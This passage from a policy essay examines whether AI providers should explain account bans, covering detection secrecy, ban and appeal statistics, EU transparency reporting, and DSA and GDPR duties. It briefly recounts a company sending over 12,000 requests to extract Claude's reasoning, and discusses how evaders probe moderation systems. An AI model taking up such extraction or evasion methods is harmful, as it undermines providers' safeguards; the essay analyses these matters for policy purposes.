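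AI companies already disclose more in their public reports about what users did than about the signals used to detect them. Anthropic disclosed that the person in Bangladesh had generated headlines in batches of 15, named the program that did it and quoted the person's own description of the output as "fake news". It said only that its new detections used the operation's "behavioral signatures". Anthropic chose which details to publish and had already banned the accounts, so this doesn't show that it could safely describe the conduct in every notice. But it is evidence against the idea that describing what a banned user did is always too dangerous.

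### Alerting the subject of an investigation

An investigator may want to find all of a group's accounts before the group realises it is being investigated. Anthropic says it tries to trace accounts on reselling networks to a specific organisation "instead of banning proxy accounts individually", so that it can act against the whole organisation. After a ban reached only some of its accounts, Alibaba switched to a second pool. If the notices had also explained how Anthropic linked the accounts in the first pool, Anthropic might have had more trouble finding the second.

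Other companies may be investigating the same people. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the scam network described in July's report, and OpenAI passed further information to other companies and the authorities. A detailed notice from one company could warn the group while another company was still collecting evidence.

The risk is more serious when a provider has contacted the police. If OpenAI told someone planning an attack that it had suspended their account over messages about a particular school, they would know which plan the company had discovered. They might destroy evidence or act sooner. In some cases, banking law forbids tipping off a suspect.

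Detailed notices could also endanger people other than the suspect. Some conversations in the scam network mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, and OpenAI warned that people who carry out scams can be trafficking victims. If a worker shared an account with a supervisor, a notice quoting the worker's messages might reach the supervisor.

But the ban itself is already a warning. OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it establishes that a user has committed a bannable offence, and says most enforcement makes clear to users that "they have crossed a line". It has not said that it gives vaguer reasons when it refers a case to the police. An investigator who needed complete secrecy would have to delay the ban as well as the explanation, and the user could keep using the model in the meantime.

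The in-depth investigations that OpenAI describes cover only a "limited subset" of cases, so they would be a better reason to withhold details in those cases than to send everyone vague notices. But there is a good argument for treating all users alike. If every ordinary suspension notice described the conduct, a notice without a description would suggest that the police were involved. A provider could reduce this problem by also omitting the description in other cases, such as spam, so that a missing description could have several explanations.

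### The cost of writing notices

Explaining old suspensions leaves staff less time to find new abuse. There is little published evidence on how much time it takes. Muffett called parts of the 2021 Santa Clara Principles "massively onerous", but he was objecting to demands for statistics, such as how many people saw each post before its removal, not to individual notices.

In the invented example, if a reviewer needed five minutes to describe the conduct behind each ban, 10,000 notices would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The reviewer would spend nearly all of that time on the repeat operators. If the provider already knew which accounts belonged together, it could write one explanation for each operator and one for each of the other users, a total of 550 explanations that would take about 46 hours.

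An AI company could also have a model draft the explanation, though somebody would still need to check that it was accurate and didn't reveal a detection signal. Cost is a fair reason to keep explanations short, but a weaker reason to omit them when a reviewer has just read the flagged exchange and could copy it into the notice.

### Whether secrecy is a weak defence

Withholding reasons hides a provider's mistakes as well as its detection signals. For instance, OpenAI never told log4j what had gone wrong. A provider that always withholds reasons also never has to show that a particular reason would have helped someone evade detection.

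Doctorow made a more technical objection, based on a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed the requirements for a good military cipher. One was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained the system. Only the key had to stay secret, and users could change it whenever they liked. Modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can study the methods that protect online banking, and experts have spent years looking for weaknesses in them.

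Doctorow argued that content moderation fails this test because committed trolls have all day to open throwaway accounts and find the limits by trial and error, while ordinary users don't know them. Anthropic caught one AI company doing something similar with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic wrote that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable now that attackers have AI. It was referring to obscure computer systems connected to the internet, but automated testing could weaken secret moderation systems too.

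Doctorow says harassers can also use what they learn against their victims, by provoking them into breaking a rule and then reporting them. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed to have done this to Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government. The user said operators posted abusive replies to Hui on X, drew him into arguing back and filed thousands of reports against his answers. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account, but not why. If the claim is true, Hui would have needed to know which of his replies led to the restriction to point out the provocation.

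Muffett replied that keeping information from an opponent is a basic part of security and differs from hiding a spare key under the doormat. The spare key is enough to get someone in, but a person who learns one signal still has to get past the others. In a comment below the article, he compared this kind of secrecy to a computer password, which only its owner knows. The comparison doesn't help him much, because a password is the kind of secret Kerckhoffs allowed, one its owner can replace in a minute and be as safe as before.

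The better reply to Doctorow is that abuse detection has no equivalent of a password or cryptographic key, which a provider can replace with a new random one. If a signal is exposed, the provider has to find another difference between abusers and everyone else, and test that it doesn't catch too many honest users. For some kinds of abuse, there may not be another good signal. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, all the secrecy should lie in something easy to replace, but much of the secrecy in abuse detection lies in how other people behave, which the provider can't replace.

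The strength of this reply depends on the signal. A library of known illegal images works rather like a key. Everyone can know that a provider checks uploads against it, because the contents stay private and child-protection groups can keep adding to them. Providers can adjust a threshold in moments, although a lower one will flag more innocent users. Muffett himself wrote that detection methods change from week to week. If so, many signals would soon have stopped being useful anyway, and the provider loses less by disclosing one than the phrase "lost for good" suggests.

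Some defences work even when everyone knows about them. If Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling access to Claude, it can require that user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. But honest users who come under suspicion have to give up some privacy to keep their accounts. Muffett feared a wider loss of privacy. He predicted that if platforms published full details of how they detect abuse, abuse would increase until governments demanded digital identity cards.

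## The case for checking the whole system instead of each decision

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Some scholars think that, at that scale, what a provider tells each user matters less than how well its whole system works. The best-known argument for this view is about social media. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, the law professor Douek (2022) argued that the important decisions come before moderators judge any post, when a company designs its rules and systems, and that lawmakers should concentrate on those. Douek objected to the common picture of moderation as a kind of court that judges one post after another. That picture leads people to try to make platforms accountable by giving each user more due process, and Douek called the result "accountability theatre".

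*A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a post on Doctorow's blog Pluralistic about Douek's article, describes how a platform enforcing a ban on mask advertisements blocked volunteers who were making masks. A successful appeal might have restored one volunteer's post or account, but the platform would presumably have kept blocking the others until someone narrowed the rule or fixed the filter.

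Douek argued in an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech*, that enforcement at this scale is "only ever a matter of probability" and always involves error. A user can't tell from a notice, however detailed, whether the provider's thresholds sensibly balance wrongful bans against missed abuse. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, concluded that moderation should borrow from administrative law instead of the courts.

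Checking the whole system avoids much of the conflict over secrecy in AI account suspensions, because an auditor can examine a provider's detection signals and thresholds without revealing them to evaders.

Kate Klonick, whose research on Facebook Douek had criticised along with other scholars' work, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023) that they had never held the simple view Douek attributed to them. One of these scholars, Kyle Langvardt, had made nearly the same argument as Douek when he described the demand for "some kind of a hearing" as a reflex of legal culture and warned that individual challenges would not "translate to anything systemic". Klonick also distrusted Douek's proposal for a government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

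Klonick's other objection matters more to a suspended user than whether Douek's argument was new. Individual decisions are part of the system, so Klonick saw no reason to choose between checking the system and protecting the individual. Klonick feared that presenting them as alternatives would endanger the notices and appeals that advocates had worked for years to obtain.

### Anthropic's bans, appeals and overturns

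Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and bans it overturned. The latest figures are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. Earlier figures come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The percentages below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals |
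|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while overturns grew about 25-fold. If Anthropic had overturned the same share of appeals as before, it would have restored about 13,000 accounts instead of 42,000.

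Anthropic doesn't explain the rise alongside the figures. It may have made more mistakes, for instance because a new classifier flagged too many harmless accounts. Its reviewers may have become more careful, or more lenient. Or more of the bans may have involved rules where innocence is easy to prove. For example, a user accused of opening an account in an unsupported country could send a phone bill showing that they live in a supported one.

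A change in what Anthropic counts is a less likely explanation, because the jump came between the last two periods and the wording is the same for both. The first two editions mention only violations of its usage policy, while the later two add violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. That might make the first two rows of the table hard to compare with the last two.

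None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, which strictly means the share of innocent accounts that a provider flags. Calculating that would require knowing how many innocent accounts there are. Suspended users and their advocates usually use the term to mean the share of bans that were mistakes, and Anthropic's figures don't show that either.

The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of the 11.4 million total. If the bans that users didn't appeal were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number could be anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million. It could also fall outside that range, because reviewers may have restored some accounts that broke a rule and refused to restore others that didn't.

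About 96% of the bans drew no appeal. Mistakes are probably rarer among these than among the appealed bans, because a wrongly banned subscriber has a strong reason to complain, while someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts may abandon them. But a wrongly banned user of the free version may not bother to appeal, and may just open an account with another company.

The share of appeals that succeed also depends on what users know when they appeal. The invented provider suspends 10,000 accounts in a month, 300 of them by mistake. Suppose 200 of those 300 users appeal, along with 150 users who did break a rule. If the notices are vague and only 30 appeals succeed, the success rate is 9%. If the notices describe the conduct and 100 more wrongly suspended users win, the rate is 37%. The provider made the same number of mistakes in both cases, but it treated its users better in the second, where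 the higher rate makes it look worse.

When users appeal without knowing why they were suspended, a low share of overturned decisions may mean that the provider is accurate or that users didn't know enough to argue their case. This ambiguity makes it harder to replace individual reasons with statistics.

### Checking a random sample

A provider could estimate its mistakes much better by having people who took no part in the original decisions review a random sample of bans. Suppose they review 1,000 bans and find that 30 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% margin of error that runs from about 2% to 4%. For 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 230,000 to 460,000 mistakes. At five minutes a case, the reviews would take 83 hours. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of bans, so this would be practical even for a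 very large provider.

A single overall error rate could still mislead. Suppose 95% of a provider's bans fall on accounts created in bulk, and the provider is wrong about one in a thousand of those. The other 5% fall on ordinary users, and the provider is wrong about one in ten. The overall error rate is about 0.6%, which would reassure most readers even though the rate for ordinary users is 10%. The provider would need to sample the two groups separately, and ideally the bans under each major rule as well. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown of its bans by rule or say how many of the banned accounts belonged to linked groups.

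Breaking down the appeals by reason for suspension would also help. If most of the 42,000 overturned suspensions involved unsupported countries, Anthropic's location checks would be the likely cause. If most involved cyber abuse, security researchers would have good reason to worry.

Re-reviewing a sample of bans can miss mistakes, however large the sample, because the second reviewer sees the same file as the first. The file includes the security tester's request for a password-guessing script but not the contract that permits the test, so the second reviewer would probably find the request just as suspicious and count the ban as correct. Klonick's objection is strongest here, because the check would miss mistakes that users could expose if they knew why the provider banned them.

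A provider could reduce this problem by telling the users in its sample what conduct led to their bans and inviting them to reply. It would have to write perhaps a thousand explanations instead of millions. It would also learn how many bans seemed right from the records but proved wrong once the user replied, which would be strong evidence of how useful individual explanations are.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report in the EU

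The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish statistics on how they moderate content. OpenAI's first report under the Act covered 17 February to 31 December 2024. Its section on the "possible rate of error" gave no error rate. OpenAI said that the findings of violations behind account terminations typically came from manual review, and that a new version of its moderation model had scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test. Readers can't work out how often the new model is wrong without knowing how good the old one was.

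OpenAI's report for 2025 uses a standard EU template, and the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company filled it in. The report covers ChatGPT and its search function, the customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. It does not list the API. OpenAI breaks down its actions by type of violation, detection method and type of restriction, which is much more detail than Anthropic gives for its worldwide bans.

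OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, under the heading "Provision of the service Suspension". If it warned 900 users and suspended 100, the report would show 1,000 suspensions. OpenAI may have had little choice, since warnings don't fit easily among the template's restrictions, such as removal, demotion and termination. But anyone who used the total to work out how often OpenAI suspends people, or how often suspended people complain, could be wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI may also record several actions for one piece of content, for instance if it removes a shared item and closes the account that shared it. It discloses both practices and warns that its data may not be comparable with other companies'.

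Anthropic's first report covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. Anthropic said the template was "not always suitable" for such a service. The report also includes web addresses that Anthropic's search supplier blocked on the company's instructions, so it mixes actions against websites with actions against users. Its totals are not comparable with the 1.45 million accounts Anthropic banned worldwide in the second half of the year.

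OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives no such worldwide total and no headline figure for bans, appeals or overturns. It does show that the company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026 and received 794 government requests for user data. When users reported a wave of bans in November, they had no earlier number to compare it with.

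Outside audits would suit Douek's approach better than statistics a company compiles about itself, and at least part of ChatGPT will have to undergo them. In 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, such services must have independent audits every year and can be forced to give regulators data. Slaughter and May, another law firm, noted that OpenAI will also have to give approved researchers access to data. Tech Policy Press pointed out that it isn't settled how far the designation covers ordinary conversations that don't search the web. These duties won't apply to Claude for now, because Anthropic puts its EU users well below the threshold of 45 million a month.

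### When a company's numbers disagree

Social media companies have reported under the Act for longer, and their track record shows how far outsiders can trust such figures. Besides publishing summary reports, online platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public database run by the European Commission. The Commission aligned the database's categories with those in the reports so that people could check one against the other.

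*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight large platforms' transparency reports with all 630 million database records they filed for the second half of 2025. The comparison covers actions that each platform said it took on its own initiative under its terms. Facebook's numbers were close, with 184 million actions in the database and 172 million in its report. YouTube reported 30 million actions, excluding advertisements, but filed only 170,000 matching records. X reported 21 million actions and filed no matching records.

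The reports and the database need not agree exactly. Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*, which compares the two for a larger group of services, notes that the reports count measures while the database counts statements, and one statement can cover several measures. This difference might explain a gap like Facebook's, but could hardly explain one of more than a hundredfold. Maynard also found that platforms classify similar decisions differently. Most label nearly all of them as their own initiative, while Snapchat attributes 72% of its records to notices of illegal content.

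Companies also give conflicting accounts of automation in their reports and database records. Pinterest reported detecting 99% of violations solely by automated means, but by Maynard's count, fewer than 1% of its database records mention automated detection. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated. They scored X at 1 out of 5 for its database records and 4.67 for its report, and suspected that separate teams prepare the records and the report.

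Careful researchers can reach different totals for the same company. Trujillo and colleagues give 19.8 million own-initiative actions for Snapchat, and Maynard gives 11.3 million. They may have used different versions of Snap's report, since Snap replaced its February report with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April.

The database would be a poor tool for finding wrongful suspensions even if every number matched. The records contain no personal information and can't be linked to a particular post or user, so nobody outside the platform can review the decision. Earlier studies cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms mostly justify their decisions as responses to violations of their terms, without saying which provision was violated. The format also suits posts better than accounts. More than three quarters of Meta's records concern accounts,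 and Meta files them under "other".

The template for the summary reports includes two more useful measures of a platform's automated moderation, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke a rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system caught. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. At face value, that precision means 4% of its automated flags were wrong. Maynard's table lists 149 million solely automated measures for Facebook in the EU over six months. If the same precision applied to all of them, about 6 million were mistakes.

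For user content, YouTube reported a precision of 86%, a recall of 0.15% and an accuracy (the share of all items classified correctly) of 99%. These figures can all be true at once. If about 1% of items break a rule and the system misses nearly all of them, it is still right about the other 99%. The public may therefore learn very little from a provider's claim of 99% accuracy. YouTube may also have calculated recall in an unusual way, and outsiders cannot check any platform's figures.

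Appeals on these platforms succeed about three times as often as appeals to Anthropic. Agence Europe reported Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. But many of those decisions concerned single posts, and people whose posts are removed can usually guess why, while many banned AI users can't. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes or is less willing to correct them.

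### How the transparency index treats enforcement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 one-point indicators. The two indicators on enforcement are whether a company discloses how it enforces its acceptable use policy and whether it discloses enforcement statistics. Earlier editions scored companies on whether they justified enforcement decisions to users and let users appeal. The 2025 edition dropped those indicators and added the one on statistics.

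The index has thus moved in Douek's direction, though Wan and colleagues don't present the change as a judgment on whether companies should give users individual reasons. A company can now stop explaining its bans without losing a point. The new indicator covers only whether the company discloses enforcement statistics, and its definition doesn't mention error rates.

Voluntary disclosure appears fragile. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and xAI (now SpaceXSI) shared last place with Midjourney at 14. Some of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter, but companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. If users depended on published statistics for protection, most companies could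 withdraw that protection whenever they liked, unless a law required them to publish.

### Whether statistics help evaders

Totals like Anthropic's barely help an evader. Somebody who runs 5,000 accounts already knows how many the provider banned and how soon, and can learn more about its detection from that than from a worldwide total published months later.

More detailed figures carry more risk. The EU template asks very large platforms to report accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages, and a platform that reported low recall in one of them would be telling abusers which language to use to avoid detection. Only Facebook and Instagram reported for all 24. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Neither Trujillo and colleagues nor Maynard studied whether abusers read these reports, so it's hard to say how serious the risk is.

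A provider could limit the risk by publishing precision and giving recall only to auditors. Wrongly banned people and their advocates need to know how often flagged users were innocent, which precision shows. Recall shows how much abuse gets through, and evaders would most like to know that. Rare offences need more care because even a count of bans could reveal too much. If a provider reported three bans for work on biological weapons in one month, a group that had just lost three accounts might guess that the provider had discovered its work. Longer reporting periods and broader categories would hide such cases.

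Anthropic already publishes one breakdown by detection method. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. Another 193 concerned offences such as grooming, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. The split may only reflect what people upload, though an abuser might infer from it that new images are less likely to be caught. Anthropic evidently thought the breakdown was safe enough to publish, and a similar table for bans would reveal no more about any particular signal.

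Some companies leave spam out of their statistics. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that it doesn't typically include data on spam, but made an exception to warn users about a rise in phishing. It gives no reason for usually leaving spam out. Secrecy may play a part, but volume is probably a better explanation, because one large category can obscure the rest. In Maynard's table of 24 services, Google Shopping alone accounts for about half of the 4.3 billion own-initiative measures. A reader who saw only the total would learn very little about how platforms treat people, because so much of it concerns product listings.

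When a company leaves spam out of its record, it also leaves out anyone it mistook for a spammer. Anthropic may have the opposite problem. If most of its 11.4 million bans were of accounts registered in bulk, readers can't distinguish the ordinary users in that total. Listing bulk accounts on a separate line, with their own appeals and overturns, would deal with both problems without revealing how the provider recognises them.

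## What the law requires providers to tell users

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, requires both the system-wide checks that Douek favours and the individual notices that Klonick wanted to protect. Services that store users' content must give reasons to each user they restrict. The United States has no general rule of this kind. European lawmakers wrote the DSA with social networks, marketplaces and file hosts in mind, so it's unclear how much it helps people who lose access to a chatbot.

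### What Article 17 requires

Prighter's *Statement of reasons* reproduces Article 17 of the Act, which applies to every provider of a hosting service, a service that stores information for users at their request. The provider must give a user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons if it hides or removes their content, stops their payments, suspends all or part of the service, or suspends or closes their account. This duty applies when the provider acts because it believes something the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms.

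Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter from a book on the Act, that this list of restrictions is exhaustive and that even very small companies must comply. Article 17 therefore doesn't cover a warning that restricts nothing, even one as vague as the "cyber abuse" emails that OpenAI's users complained about. But Husovec counts slowing a service down as a restriction. If Article 17 applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to give reasons to users whose answers it delays because it rated their earlier requests as risky.

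Article 17 applies less clearly when a provider bans someone for living in an unsupported country or sharing a login, because the article concerns information that the user provided. Husovec argues that the Act's rules on content are also meant to cover behaviour, which would extend them to more of these bans.

On the scale of five levels of detail, Article 17 goes as far as the user's conduct.

| Level of detail | What the provider must disclose under Article 17 |
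|---|---|
| Action | The type of restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies |
| Rule | The law or the contract term on which the provider relied |
| Conduct | The facts and circumstances behind the decision, and why the content broke the rule |
| Detection signal | Only whether automated means played a part and, where relevant, whether someone had reported the content |
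| Threshold | Nothing |

In the invented notice to the security tester, the provider would comply by describing the request for a password script, explaining why it broke the rule, disclosing that software had flagged it, and telling the tester how to appeal. The provider could leave out the classifier's rating and the limit of ten requests.

Article 17 contains no general exception for users who might misuse the reasons. The provider has some discretion, because the statement of reasons need only be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". It could argue that it can't reasonably give a detail that would expose a detection signal. But the statement must also tell users enough to appeal effectively, so this argument would be a weak justification for refusing to say what the user did.

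Providers must give their reasons by the date the restriction begins, "regardless of why or how it was imposed". A company that has banned half of a scam network has no express right under Article 17 to withhold its reasons while it looks for the other half.

The only exception aimed at evaders covers "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Husovec thinks it is meant for spam bots and automated propaganda but considers it narrow, because non-commercial deceptive mass content, such as war propaganda, usually wouldn't qualify. The exception gives odd results for the kinds of abuse AI companies describe. A network in the EU that generated thousands of fake investment offers would probably get no statement of reasons. Someone in the EU who used 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news, as the person in Bangladesh did, could be entitled to 29 statements unless the stories counted as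 commercial.

The exception depends on what kind of content the provider removed, not on what the recipient would do with the reasons. People whom a provider mistakes for spammers are still legally owed a statement of reasons, but the provider will think the exception applies to them.

Most of the large operators described in the AI companies' reports were outside the EU, so they are not entitled to a statement under the Act. This somewhat reduces the risk from Article 17, though people who disguise their location may look like European customers.

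### Appeals and the complaint about Facebook

The Act gives further rights to users of online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' content available to the public. Article 20 requires platforms to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and prohibits them from deciding complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform pays the body's fees if it loses.

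Users can't make much use of either route unless they know the reasons. In 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights group in Berlin, filed a complaint with the Irish media regulator on behalf of an Irish campaigner, arguing that Facebook's reasons were too vague. *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* relies mainly on the records that Meta sends to the Commission's public database. Meta cited section 3.2 of its terms whether the category was violence, fraud or self-harm. That section covers everything unlawful, misleading or fraudulent, and any breach of Meta's other policies. In the field for explaining why the content broke the terms, Meta wrote only that it did.

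GFF also cited an analysis by the magazine *Der Spiegel* of Meta's decisions to delete or restrict Facebook posts in the last three months of 2024. In 92.8% of them, the main reason Meta gave was a general violation of Facebook's rules.

GFF cited German legal commentaries to argue that a provider must name the exact provision, identify the content and explain how the provision applies to it, and that standard wording isn't enough. This follows closely from Article 17, which separately requires the contractual ground and an explanation of why the content is incompatible with it. If the regulator agrees, a notice as general as log4j's would also be inadequate wherever Article 17 applies.

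The database is weaker evidence of what Facebook told its users. Companies must keep personal data out of it, so Meta could have quoted a post to the user and left the quote out of the database. GFF says users often can't tell why Facebook suspended them, and many people told the Oversight Board the same. But GFF's exhibits on Meta's reasons are screenshots of the database and of Meta's policies.

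A good notice also achieves little if the user can't reply to it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems didn't let users explain their side or submit evidence.

### Whether a private chat is covered

All these rights depend on how the law classifies a chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet the additional duties. Some reports say the end of December, perhaps because they counted from the day of the announcement. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September, four times the threshold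 for designation.

The designation doesn't settle whether OpenAI owes suspended users an explanation, because the duties it adds, such as audits and yearly risk assessments, concern the service as a whole. Article 17 imposes a separate duty, which has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024.

It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the Act should now apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has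 to assess. But even if OpenAI had to assess the risk of wrongful suspensions, that wouldn't require it to explain them to the users affected.

For a suspended user, the important question is whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is, because users provide their prompts and expect ChatGPT to store them. Users return to old conversations, continue them and share them. They don't expressly ask OpenAI to store their prompts, but Lorente and Gardhouse consider an implied request sufficient. They note that the Act uses the phrase "direct request" for making information public but not for storage.

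Philipp Hacker and colleagues had taken the opposite view in 2023. They argued that users of a large generative model request information and hardly provide it, because the model writes the text. They cited a ruling that a company can lose its status as a host by actively promoting users' content, and reasoned that a company whose model generates the content is even more involved.

Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers aren't hosted content, but they think the prompts are. Their argument seems the better one for suspensions, since providers often suspend people for what they typed or uploaded. A court might hesitate to call every website that stores something its users type a host, since almost all of them do. But people deliberately keep and use their chat histories, as Kanon0917 did with the outlines for a research paper. The argument is weaker for the API, where developers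 send a request to get an answer and can keep their own copy.

Stan mentions a possible reason not to classify chatbots as platforms. Platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post, and applying that to a chatbot would imply that its answers are other people's content. This concern matters less for the duty to give reasons. Husovec stresses that a company's duties under the Act don't depend on whether it is protected from liability. OpenAI could also be a host of prompts without being a host of answers.

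Even if Article 17 covers private chats, Articles 20 and 21 probably don't, because users don't publish anything in a private chat. Lorente and Gardhouse would treat custom GPTs differently, since any registered user can find the public ones. Someone whose public GPT OpenAI had blocked could then take the dispute to an outside body, while someone banned over a private conversation would get reasons but no outside review. OpenAI might answer that the catalogue of GPTs is a minor part of ChatGPT. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a minor public feature that can't be used without the main service doesn't make a hosting service a platform.

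OpenAI seems to accept that the Act covers at least some suspensions. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 included ChatGPT accounts it had terminated over content. In its 2025 report, which also covered ordinary chats, OpenAI said users could challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. But the duty to publish such reports covers more kinds of service than Article 17 does, so OpenAI can report a suspension without admitting that it owed the user a reason.

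In the overview of its report, Anthropic says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act but doesn't name them. Conversations that users share through a public link are an obvious candidate. If private chats aren't included, Article 17 wouldn't apply to most people who lose a Claude account over what they typed.

### Explaining automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU and handle their personal data, whether or not a chatbot counts as a host. When software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", have a human review the decision, and contest it.

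In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that suggested her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

The Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. A description of every step wouldn't meet this requirement, and neither would a mathematical formula, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have led to a different result.

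The GDPR goes further than Article 17 of the Digital Services Act in one respect. Suppose software closes an account because its payment card matches that of a banned user. Under Article 17, the provider might try to say only that an automated system had linked the accounts. Under the GDPR, the user could ask which personal data the system had used, and the answer would include the card. Explaining how different data would change the result is useful to a borrower who can pay off a debt, but it would effectively advise someone evading a ban to use another card.

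Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further explanation would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company can't refuse outright for this reason and must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance.

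An AI provider could probably use this procedure for a detection signal if the signal is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and the provider has taken reasonable steps to protect it. That would keep the signal from evaders while letting someone independent check the claim. But it would be slow, and no authority could do it for more than a small fraction of the millions of bans a large provider issues.

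Many bans may fall outside these rules. In 2024 OpenAI's account terminations typically rested on manual review, although an automated system counted violations and sent warnings. A provider that has a person check every ban can therefore reduce mistakes and avoid having to explain its software's logic. The effect on the user must also be serious, so losing a chatbot needed for work might qualify, but losing one used for recipes hardly would. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company that loses its API account can't rely on it.

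Users can request a copy of their personal data even if a human made the decision. The Court noted that data a company generates about someone also counts as personal data, and that the customer could ask for her actual credit profile. A risk score that OpenAI attached to a user's account would probably count too, so the user could obtain it unless disclosing it would unduly harm the rights of others. A company normally has a month to respond, so it may reject the user's appeal before the user receives the data.

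### How courts have treated the risk of gaming

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was mainly about trade secrecy. Dutch courts have dealt more directly with the argument that people will use an explanation to cheat.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and Ola had given drivers scores for their probability of committing fraud. The companies argued that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets and help drivers get around fraud checks. The court found that these concerns didn't justify leaving drivers without an explanation of decisions that could take away their income. It also considered the human involvement in Uber's decisions little more than symbolic, so the rules on automated decisions applied even though Uber had a review team.

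The drivers were in a similar position to a developer who loses an AI account. They knew Uber had accused them of fraud but not which trips or actions it meant. In October 2023, after the ruling, a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber still hadn't given two drivers an adequate explanation and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

In July 2024, an Amsterdam court applied both the DSA and the GDPR in a dispute over a social media account. X, formerly Twitter, had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, harder to find. Its software had wrongly linked one of his posts to child abuse material, when the post criticised a European proposal against such material. When Mekić asked what had happened, X sent him general replies. The court held that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA by failing to give him a proper statement of reasons.

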